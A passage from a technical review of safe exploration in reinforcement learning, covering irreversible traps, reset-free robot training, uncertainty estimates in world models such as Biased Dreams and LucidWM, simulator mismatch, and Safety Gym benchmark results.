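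Finally, the theorem does not apply to agents with goals other than asymptotic optimality. A Bayes-optimal planner may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, and Mentee aims only to do as well as its mentor. The result still broadens the well-known finding that agents designed for low regret in environments without traps fall into traps where these exist. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, and Cohen and colleagues show that even this is too strong for an agent that has to survive.

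### The replies

Defenders of the assumption that every mistake can be undone can argue that it holds in many tasks and makes learning possible with very little prior knowledge. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm designed around this assumption can fail catastrophically when it is false, because the algorithm does not account for exactly the events that would destroy it. By contrast, an algorithm designed for normally distributed noise usually performs only slightly worse when the noise has another distribution. Plaut and colleagues add that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

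The objection is sound when nobody has checked the assumption that every mistake can be undone, but it does not apply when the designer knows the assumption is true, as with a robot in a padded test hall with a technician nearby.

An agent can also train where mistakes are reversible and be deployed only after it has finished learning. Plaut and colleagues doubt that this is enough for very general agents, which will eventually meet situations that were missing from training. This matters less when the training environment closely resembles the real one.

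A third reply is to accept a weaker goal. Plaut and colleagues compare their agent only with a mentor. A method that Ortner and Ryabko published in 2012 also handles infinitely many states and assumes that similar states behave similarly, but it relies on recoverability and has no mentor. The regret bounds of the two methods grow with time at the same rate, so by this measure a mentor can replace recoverability without slowing learning.

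Leike considered asymptotic optimality the only objective standard that an agent can meet in general environments, but he did not find it fully satisfactory and left open what a good standard would be.

### Robots that learn without a person to reset them

In robotics, a reset requires someone to put the objects back or build a device that does so. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024) notes that this can take considerable time and effort even for simple behaviours.

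That paper introduces MoReFree, a model-based agent that is reset only once, at the start of training. It divides its practice between three kinds of goal: unexplored states, the states it will be tested on, and the task's starting states. By practising the return to a starting state, it learns to reset itself. The paper evaluates it on eight simulated tasks that involve handling objects or moving around. With only minor changes, PEG, the earlier agent that travels to a well-chosen goal and explores from there, also outperformed the best previous reset-free method, which had no model.

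*Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) surveys other projects that solve the problem in similar ways. Leave No Trace trains one policy for the task and another for the reset. MEDAL++ learns to do a task and to undo it. Some robots practise tasks that each start where another ends. In Robot-Trains-Robot, one robot automatically resets a humanoid and supports it while it learns.

This research shows that robots can often do without a human helper when the task can be undone. A policy can learn to take a cup back out of a cupboard, for example, but not to restore a broken cup.

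### Exploring along a single path

Control theory offers a stricter test, in which the agent has one uninterrupted run and may never break a safety limit. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, give what they describe as the first method that learns unknown dynamics in this setting and is guaranteed to end up close to optimal. It is called SageDynX, and it repeats these steps:

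1. It calculates the highest return that any plausible model of the dynamics would allow, and a cautious estimate of the best return among plans that are safe under all plausible models. If the two are close, it stops exploring and uses the safe plan.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a plan that stays within the limits and ends in a known safe set under every plausible model, and that visits a poorly known state under at least one of them.
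3. It follows this plan until it has collected an informative measurement.
4. It refits the model and plans again from where it is.

SageDynX always has a way back to the safe set but rarely has to use it, which saves time compared with a method that returns after every excursion. It must be able to return under every model it still considers plausible. This is stricter than the return condition of Moldovan and Abbeel, which averages over the agent's beliefs.

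An agent that does not know its own dynamics cannot be sure of reaching the state it wants to investigate. Prajapat and colleagues show that it learns something in any case. If the real path stays close to the plan, the agent reaches the poorly known state. If the path departs from the plan by more than a calculable amount, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the agent has just measured where. With an error of at most e per step, including noise, the departure after h steps is at most

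e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1)),

where L limits how much a small difference in state can grow in one step. For e = 0.01 and h = 20, this is 0.09 if L = 0.9, 0.2 if L = 1 and 1.9 if L = 1.2. In a system that amplifies small differences, the guarantee therefore becomes weak over long plans.

Prajapat and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that had to trace a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances, and on a simulated racing car. Over ten runs with different random seeds, its regret on both tasks was about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that did not learn during the run and one that explored for a fixed period before pursuing reward. Calculating one set of controls for the car took about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real driving.

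The method needs no resets, but the agent must start in a small set of states where a known policy can keep it safe indefinitely, and it must be able to steer from any state in the set to any other. It also needs correct error bounds for its model and a known limit on the noise. It then gradually extends what it can do, exploring only when it is assured of being able to return to the set. Like ActSafe, it never finds a safe policy that can be reached only through unsafe ones.

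SageDynX would not enter the corridor, because under one plausible model it could not get back. It gives up any reward that lies beyond a point of no return, and its performance is guaranteed to be near-optimal only among the remaining policies, so it does not contradict Heaven or Hell.

### ARC-AGI-3, where a fatal move costs a few actions

Recent results on video games show how well an agent can explore when mistakes do little harm. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions. The player must act to learn what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning.

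The games' rules make every error reversible. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a player can restart the current level at any time, which uses one action and keeps completed levels. After a "game over", restarting is the only valid move. Some games also have an undo button.

The score for a level is the square of a ratio, the number of actions people need divided by the number the player used. Suppose people need 20 actions, and an AI makes a fatal move on its tenth action, restarts, and then finishes in 20. Counting the restart, it has used 31 actions, so it scores (20/31)², or 42 percent. Eleven harmless wasted moves would have lowered the score by the same amount. The designers intended this, and treat risk as one of several resources that the number of actions measures.

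In March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning between requests, and 62.7 percent when it could keep only its notes. In one run where it kept its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used them to plan. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent and models from Google and Anthropic above 97 percent.

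These agents build accurate models of unfamiliar environments from very little experience, which weakens the argument that exploration has to be long and wasteful. Fewer attempts also mean fewer chances of disaster. But the games are deterministic, so an agent can learn for certain what a fatal move does by making it once, and the score penalises a "game over" no more than a detour of the same length. A version that ended the whole game at the first fatal move would test whether agents can use the same models to recognise an irreversible mistake before making it.

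### What would settle the question for a particular machine

Whether a mistake can be undone depends largely on who has to recover from it. A company with 1,000 delivery robots can send one into the corridor and tell the others what it finds. If the corridor is a shortcut, each of the other 999 gains 5, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 5 × 999, or about 1,500. The robot sent in can lose at most 5, so the company should send it even if every corridor that is not a shortcut is a pit. A robot that falls in can't recover, but losing it is a minor expense for the company. If the hazard is a collision with a pedestrian, the other robots' gains can't make up for the harm, however many robots there are.

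Designers can measure how long an agent takes to return from the worst states it reaches and compare that with its horizon. They can also count how often someone has to rescue it during trials. These tests need many attempts. If 300 attempts to return all succeed, the designers can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1 in 100 would fail, and an agent that explores for years may need to return many thousands of times.

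The tests also cover only states that the machine has already visited, but the dispute is about unvisited states. For those, the designers need a physical reason to expect that the machine can get back from them, such as a net under the drone or motors too weak to damage the arm. Without such a reason, they should assume that some mistakes will be permanent.

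## Does the model know where it is ignorant?

An agent that cannot undo its mistakes has to rely on its learned model to avoid them. The bonus in H-UCRL, the penalty in MOPO and the safe set in ActSafe all depend on an estimate of how uncertain the model is about a state and action. If that estimate is near zero where the prediction is wrong, the bonus, the penalty and the safety margin are close to zero too.

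### What a missed gap costs

Suppose five networks have trained only on corridors that were shortcuts, and all five predict that the untried corridor is a shortcut too. Their disagreement is zero, so a pessimistic agent subtracts no penalty, values the corridor at 10 and walks in. Like the optimist, it now runs a risk h of falling into a pit. The error leaves the optimist no worse off, because it would have entered anyway.

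If all five networks instead predict a dead end, again without evidence, the optimist gets no bonus for the corridor and stays on the known route. At h = 0.1, it loses an average of 0.7 by doing so. The pessimist would have stayed out of the corridor anyway.

When the uncertainty estimate misses a gap in the model, an optimistic agent loses a chance to learn, but a cautious agent can lose the protection it has been giving up reward for. An estimate that is right most of the time can therefore be good enough for exploration, though a single error can cause a safety limit to fail.

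### What a calibration guarantee requires

The proofs for H-UCRL, ActSafe and SageDynX assume a calibrated model. For Gaussian processes, a standard theorem provides the error bounds that this requires. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies within β · σ of the mean prediction everywhere, where

β = B + R · √(2(Γ + 1 + log(1/δ))).

Γ is the maximum information gain from the data so far. The theorem holds even though the agent chooses where to collect its data, but it has three conditions:

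- The designer fixes the class of possible functions in advance, by choosing how similarity fades with distance.
- The designer knows a number B that limits the complexity of the true function. Steeper and more jagged functions need a larger B.
- The designer knows a limit R on the size of the noise.

With B = 2, R = 0.1, Γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, β is about 2.5. If the true function needs B = 6, β should be about 6.5, so the agent's bounds are less than half as wide as they should be. The agent may not be able to detect this from its data, because the function may be jagged only in places the agent has not yet visited. A sudden drop, such as a floor that ends at a stairwell, is worse because no finite B covers it under the common similarity function exp(−d²/2ℓ²).

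Neural ensembles have no comparable guarantee. A large network can fit almost any data, and nobody knows a value of B for the true dynamics that would limit its errors away from that data. Five training runs show how much the result varies with the starting weights and the resampled data, but this variation is much smaller than the variation among all functions that fit the data. Frauenknecht and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign of model error, assuming that the networks have enough capacity and that the ensemble is unbiased where uncertainty is low.

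### Correcting the probabilities with recorded data

Where no theorem applies, a designer can compare the model's predicted probabilities with what happened. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) adds a correction step to the usual learning cycle. The program holds back part of its data when it trains the model, then uses that part to fit a correction from predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. If only 75 percent of outcomes fall below the model's 90th percentile, the correction relabels that value as the 75th percentile.

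On the half-cheetah, the correction matched the best earlier results with half the samples that the ensemble method of Chua and colleagues needed. Malik and colleagues also tested it on LinUCB, an optimistic algorithm that repeatedly picks the option with the highest upper bound on its reward. On a census dataset, the correction raised LinUCB's total reward from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200, which shows that bad error bounds can greatly reduce an optimistic algorithm's reward. The correction made no difference on artificial data where the relationship was linear, as LinUCB assumes.

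The correction makes the probabilities right only on average, which is a problem for safety. Suppose a robot has 1,000 held-out transitions, 990 on ordinary floor and 10 at the top of stairs. If its 95 percent bounds contain 950 of the floor outcomes and none of the stair outcomes, they are still correct 95 percent of the time overall.

Model exploitation can make this worse. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that is well calibrated on average may not be calibrated on the plans the agent selects.

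### When the agent's own choices change the data

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-back data to set a guaranteed margin for its next error, without assuming anything about the class of functions. Given 99 such errors, the program takes the 95th smallest as the margin. The next error then has at least a 95 percent chance of falling within that margin, provided that the next case arises in the same way as the first 99.

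An agent that changes its policy breaks this condition. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem with pedestrians. A robot sets its safety distance based on measurements of how people move around it. The new distance changes how the robot drives, which changes how people move, so the measurements no longer apply. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift and looks for a margin at which the shift stabilizes.

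According to *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025), weighted conformal prediction handles a change in the mix of inputs, and adaptive conformal inference handles unknown changes over time. The adaptive method widens its margins after it has made too many errors, which is too late if the first error is catastrophic.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address the shift that an agent causes by changing its own policy. The agent doesn't know how the environment will respond to an action, but it can calculate how much more often a new policy would take that action than the old one. It uses this ratio to reweight the old records. It also caps the ratio at a number c, so that the new policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

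min(new probability, c × old probability).

The program starts with a small cap and keeps raising it while the estimated harm, plus an allowance for the next, unseen case, stays below the limit.

For example, suppose a fleet of robots with a safe policy has passed 1,000 corridors and entered 10 of them, and one robot fell into a pit. A new policy would enter half of all corridors. If the limit is a 1 percent chance of a fall per corridor, the largest cap that passes is about 2.6, and the robots may enter about 5 percent of corridors, up from 1 percent. If the old policy had never entered a corridor, the capped probability of entering one would be zero whatever the cap, so the method cannot justify doing something for the first time.

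Prinster and colleagues prove that the average harm stays within the limit, apart from a term that depends on how much the cap would change if one record were replaced. The guarantee does not cover each situation separately, and it requires the mix of situations to stay stable. This condition often fails in an MDP because a robot's actions determine which situations it meets next.

The main experiments involved answering medical questions, selecting training data and designing sequences of symbols, so they are only indirect evidence about robots. In the design task without a limit, the share of unusable proposals soon exceeded 80 percent. A loose limit, above 60 percent, slightly improved the best design found, probably because the program wasted fewer trials.

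### *Biased Dreams*: simulations that drift towards the familiar

All these corrections compare predictions with recorded outcomes. A planner also needs to detect errors in a long simulation before any outcome exists. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement can detect such errors in Dreamer's type of world model, which simulates the future as a sequence of codes.

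They trained agents on four simulated tasks (a cart-pole, a half-cheetah, a hopper and a walker) for a million steps each, with five random seeds per task. They repeated everything with a code made of discrete categories, as in later Dreamers, and found similar behaviour. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they added an ensemble of five networks that learned to predict the next code, and used the disagreement among the networks' predictions.

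For each trained agent, Berger and colleagues picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. From each state, they ran ten 50-step simulations in the world model, then took the same actions in the real environment (here, the physics simulator) and compared the body positions. They read the simulated positions from the model's codes using an extra decoder trained alongside it. Training this decoder hardly changed the agent's performance.

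| Starting state | Disagreement over 50 steps | Error in body position |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Stays low | Grows |
| Unfamiliar | Starts high, then quickly falls to the familiar level | Grows |

Disagreement detected the unfamiliar starting states, so it was informative about single steps, but it did not track the error that built up afterwards. Decoder inaccuracy is unlikely to explain this growth, because when the model received a real image before each prediction, the decoder gave accurate positions from familiar starting states, and the initially large errors from unfamiliar ones shrank.

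Berger and colleagues suggest that the simulations drift towards codes that were common in training. They projected the codes onto a plane and drew arrows for the model's transitions. A half-cheetah simulation that started in an unfamiliar state soon joined the main stream of arrows, even though the real body would have moved differently. In contrast, the predictions of an ensemble that worked directly with joint angles and speeds became unstable, and its disagreement stayed high. Berger and colleagues call this part of their evidence qualitative.

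If the effect is real, a robot's model might simulate a step into a stairwell and then, a few steps later, place the robot back on flat floor. The networks were trained on thousands of examples of flat floor, so their predictions agree. Their disagreement measures how predictable the next step is from the simulated state, so low disagreement doesn't show that the real robot could have reached that state.

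Berger and colleagues also found, in 1,000 simulations for each trained agent, that predicted rewards were systematically higher than the rewards for the same actions in the real environment. A trained agent's familiar states are mostly those in which it does well, so a simulation that drifts towards them tends to predict high rewards. A penalty on disagreement would miss this form of model exploitation.

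The 50-step simulations are about three times as long as those Dreamer's actor learns from, and none of the tasks contained a trap. The result is most worrying for safety checks, which need to look far ahead. Berger and colleagues suspect the problem comes from how the model learns its codes. If so, a better uncertainty measure alone would not solve it.

### LucidWM: the amount of evidence behind a prediction

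*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called LucidWM, which changes how a world model measures uncertainty and how it carries that uncertainty through a simulation.

Dreamer's code consists of categories, and for each one the model outputs a set of scores that it converts into probabilities. The conversion keeps the proportions and discards the total, so a prediction based on eight observations can look the same as one based on eight hundred. LucidWM treats the scores as amounts of evidence. If S is their total and W a constant, usually 2, the program calculates

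doubt = W/(W + S).

Evidence of 6, 2 and 0 for three outcomes sums to S = 8 and gives a doubt of 0.2. A standard Dreamer in effect uses a doubt of 0.01, equivalent to 198 units of evidence, for every transition, including those absent from its training data.

Fitting the data does not determine the total S, because different totals can give the same prediction. LucidWM therefore adds a training penalty that pulls the evidence towards zero wherever no data support it. Wen and colleagues prove that this penalty gives a doubt of 1 for an untried state-action pair if the model stores every pair separately. A neural network shares its weights among all pairs, so for networks only experiments support the claim.

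LucidWM converts each step's doubt into a trust value of (1 − doubt)/0.99 and multiplies these values together along the simulation. Two steps with a doubt of 0.4 reduce the trust to 0.61 and then 0.37, and it can't rise again even if every later step looks familiar. During training, low trust makes the agent rely less on the simulated future and more on the critic's value estimates. During planning, the program multiplies each predicted reward by the trust at that step. This makes planning cautious only when rewards are positive, because low trust also shrinks predicted penalties.

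Wen and colleagues compared LucidWM's doubt measure with seventeen others on four world models, using eleven of the others in each of two tests. In the first test, they opened a sealed room in a maze and paired random frames from that room with familiar ones. LucidWM scored the new frame higher in 77 to 96 percent of pairs, depending on the world model. With DreamerV3, an ensemble of three separately trained models did so in 21 percent of pairs, so it usually rated the new room as more familiar than the rest of the maze.

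The second test replaced the actions in a simulation with random ones. LucidWM's uncertainty rose in all 16 combinations of model and task, with increases ranging from 15 percent to more than fivefold. With DreamerV3, the disagreement among five networks hardly changed, which fits the findings of Berger and colleagues.

LucidWM also gave a warning before each of 20 consecutive falls of a half-cheetah, typically four steps ahead. Even if the falls were independent, 20 successes would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that it misses fewer than about 14 percent of falls.

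Acting on the warnings helped less consistently. In a maze with a repainted dead end, an agent that turned back when doubt stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362, but this comparison used a single pair of runs. A larger test used the survival game Crafter, where the agent chose among eight simulated futures at each step. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, weighting the futures by trust reduced deaths by about 7 percent, from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps.

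These results only partly address the problem in *Biased Dreams*. Multiplying the trust values keeps trust low after the simulation has drifted back to familiar codes, but only if doubt rose earlier. From familiar starting states, Berger and colleagues found that error grew without any rise in disagreement. If LucidWM's doubt also stayed at its minimum there, trust would remain at 1 throughout.

In one test by Wen and colleagues, dropping the least trusted fifth of simulated steps removed 32 percent of the prediction error. In similar tests on three tasks, dropping the latest steps instead did about as well. Among steps at the same depth, dropping the least trusted ones still removed up to 23 percent of the error, so trust contains information beyond how deep a step is in the simulation.

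### Where uncertainty estimates have worked

The strongest contrary evidence comes from robots whose state is a short list of positions, angles and speeds. Ensemble uncertainty worked well for such robots in Infoprop, in Dyna-SAuR and on the Mini Wheelbot. Two researchers worked on both these methods and *Biased Dreams*, and they see no contradiction. Frauenknecht and colleagues write that image-based models behave fundamentally differently and that their uncertainty is underexplored.

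Some results with images are also encouraging. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated tasks and compared three measures of uncertainty with its errors. The first is how much a predicted code changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much a prediction varies during its calculation, and the third is how much it varies between random seeds. Each measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with the error on 9,000 new 24-frame sequences from the training tasks.

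The measures also worked as exploration bonuses. On ten unseen tasks, the model's average planning score was 0.276 without new data. It rose to 0.325 after 50 episodes per task in which the agent sought out uncertain predictions, compared with 0.362 after the same number of expert episodes.

This does not refute *Biased Dreams*, because Hansen and Wang compared many sequences with one another, whereas Berger and colleagues followed simulations as their errors grew. A measure can separate easy sequences from hard ones and still fail to rise as one simulation goes wrong. Hansen and Wang also found a similar bias towards familiar data in the encoder, which could redraw an unseen maze with the walls of one from its training data. Results also vary between models. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) reports correlations of only −0.37 and −0.17 between confidence and error in generated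 robot videos.

The scores on the unseen tasks confirm that a correlation of 0.8 is good enough for choosing which data to collect next. But a safety limit depends on the cases that don't fit the correlation, and nobody has shown that these are harmless.

### Hazards that the cost function leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty about the dynamics would reveal only some hazards. Suppose a robot's cost function penalizes falls, but the robot doesn't know where the stairs are. Its model's predictions are uncertain in the unexplored part of the building, so the robot can slow down, look ahead or stay away.

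Suppose the robot parks in front of a fire exit and the cost function doesn't penalize blocking exits. The model correctly predicts that the robot will stand there and the door will stay shut. The networks' predictions agree, the predicted cost is zero, and more data will only make the prediction more certain. The error is in the cost function, so measuring uncertainty about the dynamics won't reveal it.

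Wang and colleagues distinguish such an omission from an underestimated cost, where the designer has specified the hazard but the model predicts too little of it. Better data or a penalty for uncertainty can correct an underestimate. When an agent stays within its safety budget in an experiment, this shows only that it limited the harms someone chose to count. In the race-car test of SBSRL, for instance, the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so damage that did not slow the car would not have been counted.

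The model's internal encoding can also omit a hazard. Wang and colleagues note that a feature that doesn't affect reward may still matter for safety. If the encoder has learned to ignore a wet patch on the floor because the patch never affected deliveries, a cost function that the designer later applies to the encoding cannot account for it.

### Tests that would settle the dispute

Wang and colleagues propose checking whether changes to the model's internal state alter a decision, how errors over longer simulations affect the ranking of plans, and whether the planner actively selects uncertain paths. Few of the experiments they review measure both the model's confidence about hazardous actions and the danger of the plans the agent then selects.

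Researchers could run a direct test by leaving stairwells out of a simulated robot's training data. They would train one ensemble on positions and joint angles and another on camera images, and add LucidWM as a third model. A planner would search for the best plan under each model, and the robot would carry it out. The researchers would then count false warnings and falls without a warning early enough for the robot to stop. They would also need to run randomly chosen plans, because a higher rate of missed falls among the planner's chosen plans would show that the planner exploits errors in the uncertainty estimate.

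If the camera-based ensemble alone missed the stairs, that would support the explanation in *Biased Dreams*. If both ensembles missed them, the problem would lie with ensembles more generally. If neither did, the drift towards familiar codes would matter little over this planner's horizon. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a method misses fewer than 1 hazard in 1,000 requires testing it on about 3,000 hidden hazards without a miss, which is practical only in simulation.

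To find hazards missing from the cost function, people would have to review plans whose outcomes the model predicts accurately and rates as harmless.

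## What must the agent be told in advance, and what does caution cost?

An agent that avoids unknown dangers from its first step must have information it did not gain by acting. In Heaven or Hell, an agent with no hint about its two actions picks the fatal one half the time. If it had to pass 20 such forks in a row, it would survive with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A mentor could get it through by answering 20 yes-or-no questions. A single rule that holds at every fork, such as "the fatal path has a broken handrail", would also be enough.

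As and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, ActSafe, needs prior knowledge of the system, and they call it unrealistic to expect safety without any. A method's safety record therefore depends partly on the knowledge its designers supplied.

### What each method starts with

Some methods begin with simulators or recordings. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot's policy entirely in a set of simulators. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) trains one on recorded runs before the robot acts on its own. The table compares these with the main methods from earlier sections.

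| Knowledge before the first step | Methods | Failures that the usual scores leave out |
|---|---|---|
| States, actions and the largest reward | R-MAX, UCRL2 | None, but nothing limits them |
| A prior over environments | BAMCP | None |
| Recorded data | MOPO, MOReL, FOSP | Those of whoever collected the data |
| A definition of failure and some first data | Dyna-SAuR | Those in the first data |
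| States or policies known to be safe | SafeMDP, SageDynX, ActSafe with Gaussian processes | Any that occurred while people found them |
| A definition of cost and an unrestricted warm-up | ActSafe with camera images | Those in the first 200,000 steps |
| A simulator | SPiDR, and SOOPER if its fallback policy comes from one | Simulated ones, which harm nobody |
| A mentor who avoids danger | Mentee, the delegative agent | The mentor's own past mistakes |

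Every method with a safety limit also needs someone to define what counts as harm.

ActSafe's warm-up took up 4 percent of its 5 million steps. In their paper, As and colleagues compare it to a stage in which a robot collects data under supervision. They gave every method in their comparison the same warm-up, so the ranking is fair, but the failure counts are too low for all of them. On a real robot, a warm-up like this would be acceptable only where mistakes are reversible.

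### Simulators that differ from reality

A robot can fall in a simulator thousands of times without damage, but the simulator's physics is never exactly right. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which trains one policy across many simulators that differ in properties such as friction and mass. The policy must meet any safety budget on average across the simulators.

SPiDR, by As and colleagues, gives an example in which this fails although every simulator is nearly correct. In one numerical version, an agent chooses once between actions A and B. Each may lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step. The probability of reaching that state is 0.55 for A and 0.50 for B in all the simulators, but 0.60 and 0.55 in reality.

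With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching that state incurs a total cost of 9. If the budget is 4.95, A just meets it in simulation, and the agent picks A for its higher reward. A's real cost is 5.4, and only B would have stayed within the budget. Averaging the simulators does not help because they all underestimate A's cost.

SPiDR trains with a higher cost,

cost + λ · (variance of the simulators' predictions of the next state),

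where the variance is a sum over the dimensions of the state. This resembles ActSafe's penalty, with physics simulators in place of learned models. In theory, the penalty at each step must be at least

γ · L/(1 − γ) × (largest distance between a simulator's next state and the real one),

where L limits how fast future cost can change with the state. With γ = 0.9 and L = 1, an error of 0.01 calls for a penalty of 0.09.

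Nobody can measure that distance without real data, so SPiDR uses the variance instead. The proof that this is enough assumes that reality lies close to the average of the simulators. If reality lies further away, adding more simulators does not remove the remaining error. For example, if none of the simulators includes loose carpet, they may all predict the same smooth walk across it.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, with five real trials per policy on the car and ten on the robot. Ordinary domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR stayed within the limit on both. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because the domain randomization policy often overshot the target. With SPiDR, the four-legged robot completed every trial without falling, while policies from RAMU,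 an earlier method run with its default settings, succeeded in only 12 percent of trials and fell in the rest. These results are strong evidence that an average over simulators can be badly wrong. They are weaker evidence of how rarely SPiDR fails, because there were so few trials.

SPiDR may also avoid places that are safe in reality but where the simulators' predictions differ. It cannot correct this excess caution because it does not learn after deployment. SOOPER can correct it because it learns from real experience and uses the simulator-trained policy only as a fallback.

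Wang and colleagues point out that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas the validity of a learned simulator depends on its data and how well it generalises. Engineers can check whether a floor's friction falls within a stated range, but checking whether the floor resembles the training data is much harder.

### Records without accidents

Recorded data avoid the simulator's errors, but careful operators record few accidents. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of such imbalances by changing the mix of their standard dataset, which for each simulated task contained 200 runs each from a safe policy, an unsafe policy and a random one. With a larger share of safe data, the final policy earned high rewards but often broke the limits, while with a larger share of unsafe data it became too cautious to explore. They attribute both effects to the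 world model, which learns to predict costs badly from an unbalanced dataset.

FOSP trains a policy on the recordings, then freezes it. A second policy learns online, and at each step the program picks between the actions the two policies propose, favouring the one with more predicted reward and less predicted cost. This avoids a sudden drop in performance when the agent begins to act.

The researchers also tried FOSP on a real robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. The arm first learned from 200 recorded runs in which a person steered it, including 50 in which it hit an obstacle. It then learned online, partly from further collisions, in three tasks with unfamiliar obstacles or targets. In one task, it hit an obstacle in 60 percent of 20 tests before learning online, 40 percent during that learning and 20 percent afterwards, while its success rate rose from 20 to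 50 percent.

In simulation, FOSP's costs after online learning were close to zero on most tasks. But the unsafe policy used for its dataset was DreamerV3, trained on each task for 1.5 million steps without a safety limit, and FOSP's scores do not include the collisions in that training. Relying on such data is reasonable if many robots can share the same recordings, but a comparison with a method that starts without data should count those collisions.

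### Asking a pretrained model what looks dangerous

Models trained on large collections of text and images have learned much of what people write about danger, so they might recognise hazards that appear in neither the recordings nor the cost function, such as a robot blocking a fire exit.

*VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to judge the safety of driving data. Given the front camera view and the car's speed at each recorded moment, the model returns a score from 0 (critical) to 1 (ideal). A world model learns to predict these scores for simulated futures, so the policy can train without querying the vision-language model. The lower the score, the less strongly the policy pursues reward, and a separate limit on cost applies throughout. This is meant to make a car slow down for a stopped school bus with children crossing, even if no recorded run ended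 in a collision in that situation.

Qu and colleagues report that in simulation their system drove more safely than the methods they compared it with and handled changes in traffic density better. This supports using the scores as a training signal, but a designer relying on them also needs to know how many hazards the vision-language model misses.

A calculation for the corridor shows why. Suppose a pretrained model examines a photograph of the entrance, flags 90 percent of pits and wrongly flags 10 percent of other corridors. At h = 0.1, a corridor without a flag still contains a pit with probability

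0.1 × 0.1/(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.012.

Entering only unflagged corridors is worth 6.03 on average, compared with 5.7 for walking straight in, so a Bayesian agent would use the photograph. But a designer who allows a risk of at most 0.01 per entry could not rely on it alone. A second check with the same model might miss the same pits, just as a second look through the lamp might. Every other robot that uses that model might miss them too.

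### How Safety Gym scores caution

Most measurements of how much performance an agent loses by being cautious come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, and from its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. A robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes an object while avoiding marked hazards and fragile vases. The benchmark scores reward and cost separately, as the average total of each per episode. Researchers often also report the average cost per step over all of training. A robot can carry on after hitting something, so it can still earn reward while incurring high costs.

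Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added costs to the Dreamer world model. One version simulates many action sequences before each move. If enough of them have a predicted cost below the limit, it chooses among those by reward. Otherwise it prefers the sequences with the lowest cost. Another version trains a policy to maximise

reward − λ · (cost − limit),

and raises λ while the cost is above the limit. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on various Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with either camera images or simpler sensor readings.

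A fixed limit can also stop an agent from learning. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, found that early in training the predicted long-term cost of almost every plan is high, because the policy that would continue the plan is still unsafe. Under a strict limit, the agent hardly explores, and its reward rises only once the estimates fall below the limit. Loosening the limit makes the agent break the rules far more often.

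Their method, SPOWL, instead compares each plan with its current safe policy. A plan qualifies if it is predicted to earn at least as much reward as that policy's own plans do on average, at no higher cost. This table gives reward and cost per episode after 5 million steps. TD-MPC2 is a similar planner without a safety limit.

| Task | TD-MPC2 (reward / cost) | SPOWL | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
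| Point robot, few obstacles | 27.5 / 52.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 |
| Point robot, more obstacles | 27.4 / 179.0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 |
| Point robot, buttons and moving obstacles | 33.4 / 103.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| Car, few obstacles | 34.8 / 51.2 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 61.0 / 70.9 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 |

SPOWL lost about 2 percent of the reward on the first task, half on the second and 70 percent on the third. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because the most rewarding route may run through hazards. The rest is the gap between SPOWL and the best policy that meets the limit, and nobody has computed that policy for these tasks. Cao and colleagues report that FOSP earned a reward of 18.1 at a cost of 2.1 on the button task, which suggests that SPOWL's loss there was partly avoidable. However, FOSP started with recorded data and used camera images, while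 SPOWL used other sensors.

SafeDreamer's scores also depend on who ran it. On the first task, Cao and colleagues measured a reward of 20.1 and a cost of 0.6 for a version that learned online from images. In each of the two papers, the researchers' own method performed better. SafeDreamer had zero cost on the ant task because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and could not begin to collect data, not because it was cautious.

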